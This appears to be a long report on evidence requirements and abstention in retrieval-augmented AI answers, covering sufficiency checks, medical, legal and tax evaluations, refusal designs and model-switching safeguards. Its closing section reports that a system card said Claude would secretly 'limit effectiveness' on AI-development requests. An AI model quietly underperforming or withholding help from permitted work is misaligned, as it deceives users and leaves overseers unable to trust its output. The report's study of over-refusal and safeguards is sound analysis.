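They therefore advise against abstaining whenever the evidence is insufficient. Instead, they feed a sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct into a simple statistical model, which predicts whether the answer is wrong. The company chooses how much predicted risk to accept. On one test, at the most cautious settings, adding the label to the confidence estimate improved Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10%. On another test, where Gemma was right only 18.4%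 of the time, adding the label brought no improvement.

This approach suits a general assistant, where a right answer is useful wherever it comes from. The health app has a reason to be stricter, because if the model gives a dose from memory, neither the parent nor a pharmacist can check it against a source.

### Similarity thresholds

The railway system described earlier uses the simplest gate, which rejects a query if the average similarity of its retrieved passages is below 0.3. This check takes very little computation but tests only whether the passages are on the right subject.

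Chen and colleagues show that a test of such a gate can be misleading. They take pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without, and count how often a method scores the sufficient case higher. Random scoring would get 50%. Counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage picked the right case 99.3% of the time when the unanswerable questions were about something other than the passage, but only 57.3% of the time when people had written them specifically about the passage.

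The result is for word overlap, and embeddings capture meaning better. But in the same study, UPR, a language-model method that scores passages by relevance, averaged only 72.1% across six sets of questions. A company that tests its gate only on off-topic questions could easily conclude that the gate works almost perfectly.

Averaging the similarity scores can also reject questions that the app could answer. Suppose the app retrieves five passages, one with a similarity of 0.8 and four with 0.1. The average is 0.24, so a gate set at 0.3 would reject the question even if the best passage answered it completely. The health app could use a low threshold on the best passage to filter out questions that have nothing to do with medicine, but it would need another check for the remaining questions.

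### Checking the passages before the model answers

A language model can judge sufficiency if given the definition, the question and the passages. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro all three, plus one worked example. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 115 hand-checked cases, so it made about eight mistakes. With so few cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 96%. A smaller model, FLAMe, agreed on 87.8%.

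Running a large model on every question adds cost and delay, so Chen and colleagues built a lighter check called RINSE. They first needed pairs of sufficient and insufficient cases that were hard to tell apart by incidental differences. One example asks when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. In the sufficient version, one passage names Bong Joon-ho as the director and another gives his year of birth. To make the evidence insufficient, they could delete the second passage, replace it with one about an award, or change the question to ask where he was born.

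RINSE adds together three scores, each aimed at a different kind of gap:

- The coverage score splits the question into short overlapping pieces and looks for a match for each piece in the passages.
- The answer score comes from a small model trained to pick out an answer or report that there is none. RINSE takes the strongest answer found in any passage.
- The combined-evidence score works like the probes described earlier. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters processes the question and the five best passages together, and RINSE measures whether its activations resemble those it produces for sufficient evidence.

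Long sets of passages tend to get higher scores, so RINSE also corrects for their number.

Across the six sets of questions, RINSE picked the sufficient case 83.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the best earlier method. It took a median of 36.5 milliseconds, less than any of the 12 models needed to write a short answer. It also beat a much larger commercial model, GPT-6 Luna, which scored 78.4% using the instructions from Joren and colleagues. That comparison is unfair because GPT-6 Luna answered only yes or no. When it gave both cases in a pair the same label, which happened in 26% to 57% of pairs, the researchers counted the pair as half right. If 40% of pairs tie, a check that is right about all the others can score at most 80%.

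RINSE worked much less well when used as a gate. With RINSE in front of them, the 12 open models answered 51.1% of the questions with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of those with sufficient evidence, down from 86.1%. It therefore stopped about 20% of the answers that lacked sufficient evidence and 9% of those that had it, compared with 80% and 10% for the gate in the worked example.

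If these rates applied to the 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions above, with the same chances of error, selective error would fall only from about 23% to 22%. This is probably because comparing two versions of one question is easier than choosing a single threshold for every question. A company should therefore ask a vendor for coverage and selective error at a fixed threshold, since a gate with a high ranking score can still perform poorly there.

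### Checking a draft answer

Another approach is to have the model write an answer first and then compare it with the passages. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) labels each draft as supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. If the app has the dose but not the syrup's strength, "Give 7.5 ml" is insufficiently supported, while "Give 15 ml" is refuted because it is wrong for both possible strengths.

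SURE-RAG pairs the draft answer with each passage, and a small classifier estimates the probability that the passage supports the draft, refutes it or does neither. A second, simpler classifier then labels the draft using all the results, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and any disagreement between passages. The product gives the answer only if the label is "supported" and a separate score, which penalises uncertainty, is high enough.

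The system needs to assess the passages together because simpler ways of combining the results fail. If it used only the most supportive passage, it could approve an answer when another necessary fact was missing. If it averaged the results across passages, several irrelevant ones could outweigh a clear refutation.

Qiu and colleagues tested SURE-RAG on 4,026 examples built from 900 questions that each require several facts. Some examples had full evidence and others had partial, related or irrelevant evidence. In the rest, the researchers had changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. SURE-RAG's F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was 89.5 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 72.8 on a matched sample. An ordinary classifier that read all the passages at once scored 88.9, so SURE-RAG's more elaborate design mainly makes decisions easier to inspect.

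The researchers also measured "risk", the share of answers that the evidence does not support. Risk is stricter than selective error because a correct guess counts as a failure if the evidence does not support it.

| Coverage | Risk when averaging the passages | Risk with SURE-RAG |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 25.9% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 37.8% | 36.0% |
| 70% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

SURE-RAG helps when the system answers only the questions with the strongest support, but the advantage disappears by the time it answers 70% of all questions. The risks are high partly because most of the test examples lack support by design, so a system that has to answer 70% of them will answer some it should refuse.

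The results did not carry over to longer, more natural answers. On HaluBench, a public test for detecting made-up content, SURE-RAG scored 33.4 at finding unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 73.9. Qiu and colleagues trained their system on short answers, but a health app's replies often contain several claims. A company would need to split each reply into claims and test the system again.

Like other output checks, this one costs more to run, but it can catch a model's misreading of a good leaflet, which a check of the passages alone can't.

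### Training the model to abstain

A developer can also train the answering model itself, so that the product needs no separate check. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training causes much of the problem. If every training example has an answer, the model never learns what to do when the evidence is missing.

Their method presents each question in three versions: with the supporting passages, with misleading passages added, and with only the misleading passages. The model learns to give the correct answer in the first two cases and to write "Insufficient information" in the third. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,147 such sets and tested it on 863 other questions.

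| Version of Qwen3-8B | Correct when support was present | Answered when support was missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Instructed to abstain, no extra training | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Trained only on questions with support | 66.1% | 100% |
| Trained on all three versions | 66.1% | 0% |

The trained model stopped giving unsupported answers with almost no loss of accuracy. This depended on how the researchers paired questions with passages. When they replaced the misleading passages with ones from unrelated questions, the model still answered 66.6% of the unsupported cases. It had learned to refuse when the passages were off-topic, so it had the same weakness as a similarity threshold.

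However, the full method also failed when only some of the evidence was present. When the researchers kept one supporting document and removed the others, the model answered 83.1% of the time. A score of 0% on questions with no support is therefore little reassurance for a product like the health app, which may have the dose in milligrams but not the strength of the syrup.

In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) included partial evidence in training. They wrote four versions of the evidence for each of 2,400 questions: weak, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extra material. Their three-billion-parameter model abstained on 93.4% of the weak and partial cases. It favoured answering in 83.3% of cases when the evidence was just sufficient, so it would still refuse many answerable questions.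 Adding harmless extra passages sometimes made it less likely to answer.

A model trained on the same four versions with an older method did almost as well, abstaining on 92.5% of the insufficient cases, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the new training formula. Earlier, Joren and colleagues had replaced the answers to 20% of their training examples with "I don't know", choosing questions whose passages were insufficient. They hadn't included the same question with and without the necessary evidence. On one test, their small Mistral model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2% after.

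Training adds no delay when the product is running, but the developer has to repeat it for each new model.

### Searching again

If a gate rejects the evidence as insufficient, searching again helps only if the first search missed something. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, using 293 claims and a nine-billion-parameter model. They began with small collections of documents in which the evidence was easy to find.

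The system wrongly labelled 34 true or false claims as lacking evidence. In 33 of these cases, the model had the complete evidence. It abstained on 15 of those 33 and reached a definite verdict on the other 18, which the system's safety rules overturned. For example, the model's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted a claim about Labor Day, but its verdict was "supported". A rule changed the result to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage.

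More elaborate searching used two to nine times as many calls to the model without a consistent gain. The researchers then repeated the test on full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and repeated searching did not recover the loss. A stronger model might search better, but a company shouldn't assume that a second search will fix most abstentions. It should save the passages retrieved before each abstention and have someone check whether they contained the answer.

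For dose questions, the health app can use a narrower check than any of these. Its rule already lists the facts an answer needs: the medicine, its strength, and the child's age or weight. Software can look for these in the leaflet and the conversation, and stop if one is missing. The app should search again if the missing fact belongs in the leaflet, and ask the parent if it concerns the child or the bottle. This won't work for open-ended questions, such as whether a rash is serious, because nobody can list the necessary facts in advance.

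## What evidence requirements do for medical, legal and financial answers

Giving models documents improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points in one recent medical test and reduced it by 5 points in another. The effect depends on whether the search finds the right documents and on how well the model answers without them. A check that withholds unsupported answers also blocks some correct ones.

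### Medical answers with and without documents

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* (Wang and Chen, 2026) compares the accuracy of two OpenAI models when given different documents to read. The questions were based on Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many medical studies, and the correct answer was always "yes", "no" or "no evidence".

| Documents provided | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
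|---|---:|---:|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Three abstracts from a PubMed search | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| The abstract the question came from | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| A random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

The PubMed row is the most realistic. The search left out the original review, so the models had to work from related research, and GPT-4o-mini still gained almost 20 points. The GPT-5 figures with documents are weaker evidence, because Wang and Chen extrapolated them from 500 questions that the model had first got wrong. We can learn little from such questions about how often a document leads the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

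*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) found that retrieved documents could make answers worse. The study used 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The search returned 16 passages for each question. Medical experts judged that only 21.8% of the passages contained any of the facts needed for a good answer, and 31% of the questions had no such passage. When GPT-4o was given these passages, the share of its responses that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%.

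Some of the mistakes came directly from the documents. GPT-4o told one user that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The study it cited used 400 mg to measure how the body processes the drug and did not examine which doses are safe. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and a small Llama model included some of that material in its answer.

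Kim and colleagues then built a better system. The model first reasoned about the question, and the system searched using that reasoning. A filter trained on the experts' judgments removed passages that looked irrelevant. The table shows how much each system changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without documents. The clinical cases come from the medical journal *JAMA*.

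| Model | Benchmark questions, ordinary retrieval | Benchmark questions, improved retrieval | Clinical cases, ordinary retrieval | Clinical cases, improved retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | -0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | -0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | -2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | -2.6 | -1.0 | -5.0 | -1.0 |

Improved retrieval always beat ordinary retrieval, but GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the table, did best with no documents. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what standard medical sources contain, so the retrieved passages add little and can still cause errors. Improved retrieval could also repeat the model's mistake. In one case about a child, the model's initial guess was parvovirus, so the system searched for evidence about parvovirus and missed the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

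Strong models can still need documents for information they can't have learned in training, such as new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records. Public tests rarely cover this information. Wang and Chen's models may have gained more because the questions were about the findings of specific reviews.

None of these systems had an evidence gate, so they answered even when the search failed. A gate that required at least one relevant passage would have withheld 31% of the answers in Kim and colleagues' first test. A gate that required sufficient evidence would have withheld more, because the 16 passages together contained only 40.7% of the essential facts. GPT-4o answered 68% of these questions without factual errors when it had no documents, so the gate would probably have blocked many good answers.

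### Restricting the search to trusted sites

A company can also improve the evidence by limiting where the system searches. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues tested this in March 2025 with three models from the AI search company Perplexity (*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*). The models answered 130 neurology questions, first searching the whole web and then only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which version had produced them.

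| Model | Correct with the whole web | Correct with trusted sites only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% |

OpenEvidence, a commercial tool that searches only biomedical literature, got 82.5% right. The weakest model gained most, as in Kim and colleagues' study.

The test gave the restricted search a large advantage because the researchers had written the questions from the academy's own guidelines, so in effect they told the system where to find the answers. The health app's approved leaflets do the same for questions about children's doses. Developers of a general assistant would find this much harder, because they don't know in advance which site covers the next question.

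### Citations that do not support the claim

A product may show sources without checking that they support what the model wrote. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. For example, a citation for "Give 7.5 ml" could link to a real leaflet that gives that dose, but for a different strength of syrup than the parent has.

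Models without web access often cite sources that do not exist. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), only 40% to 70% of their links were valid. Web search solved this problem for GPT-4, but nearly half of its responses still contained statements that the sources did not support. The study introduced SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions and checks each statement in a model's answer against its cited source. Its judgments agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

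*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

An unsupported statement can still be true. In Kim and colleagues' test, 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages were factually correct, compared with 97.1% of those that cited relevant ones. The gap was wider for the small Llama model (85.3% versus 94.0%).

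Deleting every unsupported statement would therefore remove many true ones. If a model writes 100 statements, 30 of them unsupported, and 95% of those 30 are true, the check would remove about 28 true statements and one or two false ones. These rates come from different tests, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Deletion may still be worthwhile for doses, where one false number can injure a child, but it would remove a lot of useful material from a general explanation of how fevers work.

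### MedFabric's retrieval-confidence gate

In *MEDFABRIC*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that decides when to trust an automatic fact-checker. They built 646 pairs of nearly identical medical answers, one true and the other containing one factual error. In one pair, the true answer refers to patients "with" head injuries and the false one to patients "without" them. The fact-checker, a language model, labels each answer as true or fabricated.

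GPT-4o had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 91.3 when given the correct passage, 60.2 with no passage, and 47.2 with a wrong one. Three people with biomedical training, who could read only short extracts, scored 53.3 by majority vote.

The gate compares the words in the question with those in the retrieved passage. If they have too little in common, it sends the case to a person. Kwok and colleagues tested it on a collection of passages, half of them correct and half deliberately wrong.

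| Cases the fact-checker handled | Macro F1 on those cases |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 61.0 |
| 76% | 65.7 |
| 60% | 70.7 |
| 50% | 74.2 |

At the strictest setting, the gate removed nearly all the wrong passages, but it also sent half the cases to people. The test contained equal numbers of true and fabricated answers, so macro F1 is probably close to the percentage of correct labels. On that assumption, the fact-checker would get about 61 of 100 cases right without the gate. With the gate, it would handle 50 and get about 37 right. The gate would prevent about 26 mistakes, but it would also send people about 24 cases that the fact-checker would have labelled correctly.

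The half-wrong collection was very artificial. When Kwok and colleagues used an ordinary search on the same questions, it found the correct passage 93% to 97% of the time, so a gate would have had few wrong passages to remove. The wrong passages were also easy to spot because their average similarity to the question was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correct ones. A real search is more likely to return a leaflet for the wrong syrup, which would pass this gate.

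It is also unclear how the wrong passages misled the fact-checker. In the gate test, it scored 33.4 on those cases, almost exactly what it would get by giving every answer the same label. A product using it would withhold true answers if that label was "fabricated" and approve false ones if it was "true".

### Commercial legal research tools

Legal research companies made strong claims for retrieval when they launched their AI tools in 2023 and 2024. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

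Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* with 202 questions, which they registered publicly before running them between March and May 2024. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams, and 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption.

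They graded the answers by hand. An "accurate" answer was correct and cited valid authority. An "incomplete" answer was either a refusal or a correct answer without citations. A "hallucinated" answer contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
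|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which had no documents. For the two Thomson Reuters tools, much of this advantage came from answering fewer questions, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Only Lexis+ AI clearly gave better answers.

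Many of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete because its library didn't cover the question. It searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not the full body of cases and statutes. Limiting the search to these sources did not make its remaining answers reliable.

A legal source can be genuine and relevant but no longer good law. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision, as valid and cited the case that overturned it. Ask Practical Law AI applied the old "undue burden" test to abortion laws, although the three articles it cited were about the end of that test. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do.

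Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law, and its AI tool seemed to avoid citing them. Magesh and colleagues found that the tool sometimes repeated the outdated rules from those cases anyway, without a citation. They consider this dangerous because readers lose the easiest way to check the claims most likely to be false. A company that filters out outdated sources should also check whether the answer still relies on them.

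Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where the model more often had useful documents but misread them. Better search would probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which needed a better check of the finished answer. Westlaw's answers also averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

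The companies objected to the study. Thomson Reuters said the first version had tested the wrong product for the questions, Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). This was a fair complaint, but the company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. After Thomson Reuters granted access, the Westlaw tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI and about twice as many hallucinated ones.

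Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters also said its own tests, based on how customers use the tool, showed about 90% accuracy. In the same article, the company said it uses hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not intend to estimate the error rate in everyday use. That could explain part of the gap between 42% and 90%, but outsiders can't work out how much from an internal test.

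LexisNexis told LawSites that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than it did, and that its own analysis showed a much lower rate. The company used "hallucination-free" to mean that linked citations lead to real documents. Lawyers also need those documents to support the argument, so the broader definition seems more useful. LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released a new version in late April 2024, after the researchers tested its tool. That objection is now stronger because the results are more than two years old and are weak evidence of how often current products make mistakes.

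### A tax system that must cite its sources

*Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a system that answers questions from 298 tax documents published by the US Internal Revenue Service, California and New York. The system has two rules for withholding an answer.

The system first measures how similar the best passage is to the question and abstains if the similarity score is below a threshold. For most questions it could answer, the score was above 0.55. If the question passes, a small Llama model writes an answer using only the retrieved passages. Every paragraph must cite a document, page range and passage. Software checks the citations and prompts the model again if any are missing or badly formatted. After several failures, the system abstains.

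The software checks only the format of a citation, so a paragraph can pass with a correctly formatted reference to the wrong page. If text-recognition software misreads a digit in a scanned tax table, the answer will be wrong even though its citation leads to the right page. A person could catch that error by opening the original.

Shanivendra tested the system on 55 handwritten questions. Reviewers found that the cited text fully supported the answer in 94.5% of cases. When the documents held no answer, the system abstained 88% of the time. The reported hallucination rate was 1.8%. If that is a share of the 55 questions, it represents one answer, and the true rate could plausibly be almost 10%.

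These results don't show that the citation rule made answers more accurate, because Shanivendra described how the system differs from ordinary retrieval but didn't measure the difference. The paper also doesn't report how many questions the system declined, so the system's coverage is unknown and its low error rate is hard to interpret.

The reviewers rated the answers 4.2 out of 5 for usefulness, but no working tax analysts or taxpayers tried the system, and Shanivendra leaves studies with professional analysts to future work. The test also excluded calculations and questions about a person's private tax records. A company can therefore learn very little from the results about a product that recommends investments or works out what someone owes, where a wrong financial answer is likely to cost a user most.

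### Accuracy and harm to users

An accuracy score may count a small omission and a dangerous mistake equally, so it can rise even when the answers are no safer. In the neurology test, graders labeled the worst answers, including potentially harmful ones, "wrong" and those with smaller problems "inaccurate". Restricting the search reduced wrong answers from the weakest Perplexity model by about a third. For the two better models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so most of their improvement came from fixing smaller problems.

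Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in 40 real dermatology cases. With improved retrieval, the small Llama model's top three suggestions included an appropriate diagnosis in 85% of cases, compared with 72.5% without documents. The model still missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases, the same number as without retrieval, but the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

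Better answers also don't always lead to better decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis in which good model output did not necessarily improve doctors' decisions. Doctors may ignore a correct suggestion, or trust a wrong one because it has a citation. Kim and colleagues say that only studies of people using these systems in practice can establish whether the systems are safe and useful.

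In law, the harm depends on whether someone catches the mistake. A lawyer can quickly discover that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find that the court held the opposite of what is in the tool's answer. People who represent themselves in court are less likely to notice these mistakes. Magesh and colleagues graded the tools' answers but did not measure how many errors lawyers caught or how many affected a client.

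None of these studies followed people who got no answer, either. A parent whose health app declines to answer might call a pharmacist or might guess the dose. To find out whether the evidence requirement prevents harm, the app's makers would have to give some parents a version with it and others a version without it, then count dosing errors in both groups, including among parents whose questions went unanswered.

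## Choosing what the user receives when a check fires

When a health app declines to answer a parent's question, the message it shows instead affects what the parent does next. A company has at least seven options for what to show, and it can combine them.

| Response | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal template | Almost any answer would be dangerous | Gives a wrongly flagged user nothing |
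| Safe completion | General information is safe but details are not | The model may still give too much detail |
| Clarifying question | One missing fact would settle the matter | Takes time, and a dishonest user can lie |
| Fallback | A weaker model's answer would add little danger | The user gets a weaker answer |
| Crisis message with a helpline | The user may be in danger | Many people don't call |
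| Referral to a person | A mistake by software could cost a life | Needs trained staff at all hours |
| Verified access | Professionals regularly need what the screen blocks | Users have to apply and qualify |

### How people react to refusals

A refusal template is a prewritten message sent in place of an answer. It costs almost nothing to send, a lawyer can approve it in advance, and users can't change its wording with a clever prompt, but they dislike receiving it.

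*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of full chatbot answers and four kinds of refusal. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight replies. Every question came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking for classic jokes was either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the effects in the paper.

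| Reply | Helpfulness | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| General information without usable details | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a suggested alternative | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Bare refusal | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Explaining a refusal made it seem much more transparent but only slightly more helpful. Giving general information did far better than any open refusal. The motive people imagined having had almost no effect on their satisfaction, so those pretending to have bad intentions wanted an answer about as much as everyone else.

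The questions were very mild, such as how vaccines work and what the benefits of a balanced diet are, and almost anyone would find refusing to answer them strange. The ratings are therefore a better guide to how people react to false positives than to their reactions to refusals of dangerous requests. The participants were also playing a role and read one prewritten reply at a time, so the study can't show whether a refusal makes real users leave or try again.

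The best-liked type of refusal, as Zheng and colleagues defined it, seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and does not include any statement that information is being withheld. Participants still rated it about as transparent as an explained refusal, so a company that relied on such ratings could end up misleading its users.

### Training a model to give safe completions

A safe completion leaves out dangerous details and can say openly that it is doing so. OpenAI introduced training for safe completions with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about the battery and wiring needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a neutral version in full but refused a blunter version that asked for the same facts. When given the neutral version, GPT-5 declined to provide the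 numbers, explained why, and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, reasons about the policy and writes an answer. It can answer fully, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative. Another model removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the model on the remaining examples without the policy text, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

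In the second stage, the model practises on requests and receives a reward for each answer. One scoring model rates helpfulness, *h*, from 0 to 1, and another rates safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

These invented scores show the effect for a dual-use question.

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
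| General guidance and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer way to reach the user's goal, so the model can get a good reward even when it has to withhold what the user asked for.

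OpenAI also changed the policy itself. The old rule on illegal activity required the model to refuse requests that looked like a search for instructions. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model may describe common car-theft methods in broad terms, but it should still refuse if the user says they plan to commit a crime.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, using an automated grader. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious prompts. GPT-5 is a newer and more capable model, so these gains can't be attributed entirely to the new training.

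A fairer comparison used two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others, but did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because a bare refusal receives the lowest score on that scale.

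Human reviewers, who did not receive OpenAI's policy, also preferred safe completions. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, a mix of harmless, dual-use and malicious requests.

| Models compared | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched small models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
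| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The matched small models were equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful.

This is good evidence that a model can refuse less without becoming less safe. But the graders scored one answer at a time, so the results don't show whether an attacker could assemble dangerous instructions from several partial answers. OpenAI was also testing its own method. A company that rents a model can ask for safe completions in its instructions, but it would need to test whether the model follows them.

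### Asking before answering

A clarifying question works well when an honest user has left something out, but it does little to stop an attacker.

Model replies already include requests for missing facts when the format allows it. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models four emergency cases written the way a patient might describe them. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice on how urgently to seek care depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Scoring only the first reply doesn't show whether the next one would have been right.

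Asking directly about possible self-harm is normal practice. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes a crisis-line method in which the helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves, encourages them to accept help and then refers them to it. A chatbot that skips the question can miss an obvious warning. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a user mentioned losing their job and asked about tall bridges in New York, and GPT-4o replied with a list of bridges.

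If someone asks the health app how many paracetamol they can take "at once", it could likewise ask whether the tablets are for pain or whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves.

### How fallback works in Claude

When Anthropic's classifiers block a request to Claude Fable, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the replacement depends on the subject:

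- Opus 4.8 receives requests about offensive cybersecurity.
- Opus 5 receives requests about biology, chemistry and the development of advanced language models.
- No model receives requests that try to extract Claude's private reasoning. Claude blocks them outright.

In Anthropic's own apps, Claude re-runs the whole blocked request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user changes it back. Changing back may trigger another switch because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

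Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and they can rewrite the message or send it to another model. The replacement model has its own safeguards, so it may also refuse.

Developers who build software on Claude through its API have to set up fallback themselves. Without it, a blocked request returns the HTTP success code, 200, with "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. An example response in AWS's documentation contains no reply text, so an app that checks only for error codes could show its user a blank message.

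Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises developers to check for refusals, retry on another model and clear the conversation's context automatically. Clearing the context prevents the same text from triggering another block. In the health app, it could also delete the child's age and the syrup's strength, so the parent would have to type them again.

The bill depends on when the block happens and which classifier caused it.

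| What happens | What the customer pays |
|---|---|
| Fable's cybersecurity classifier blocks the request before any output | Nothing for the blocked request |
| Fable's biology, model-development or reasoning-extraction classifier blocks it before any output | The charge for the blocked request |
| A classifier stops an answer partway through | The input and the text produced so far, at Fable's rates |
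| An Opus model answers instead | The Opus answer, at Opus rates, in addition to any charge above |

Anthropic also gives a credit for the cost of having the weaker model reprocess text that Fable had already stored. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before output. It now charges for them in three categories, which it says have the fewest false positives, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the classifier therefore pays for both the block and the weaker model's answer. The charge may be trivial for a short question, but it could add up for an automated assistant that sends long files with every request.

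### The hidden safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic did not always tell users when a safeguard had affected their answer. Fable 5's system card said that Claude would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. A researcher could have received deliberately weaker help and assumed it was Claude's best work.

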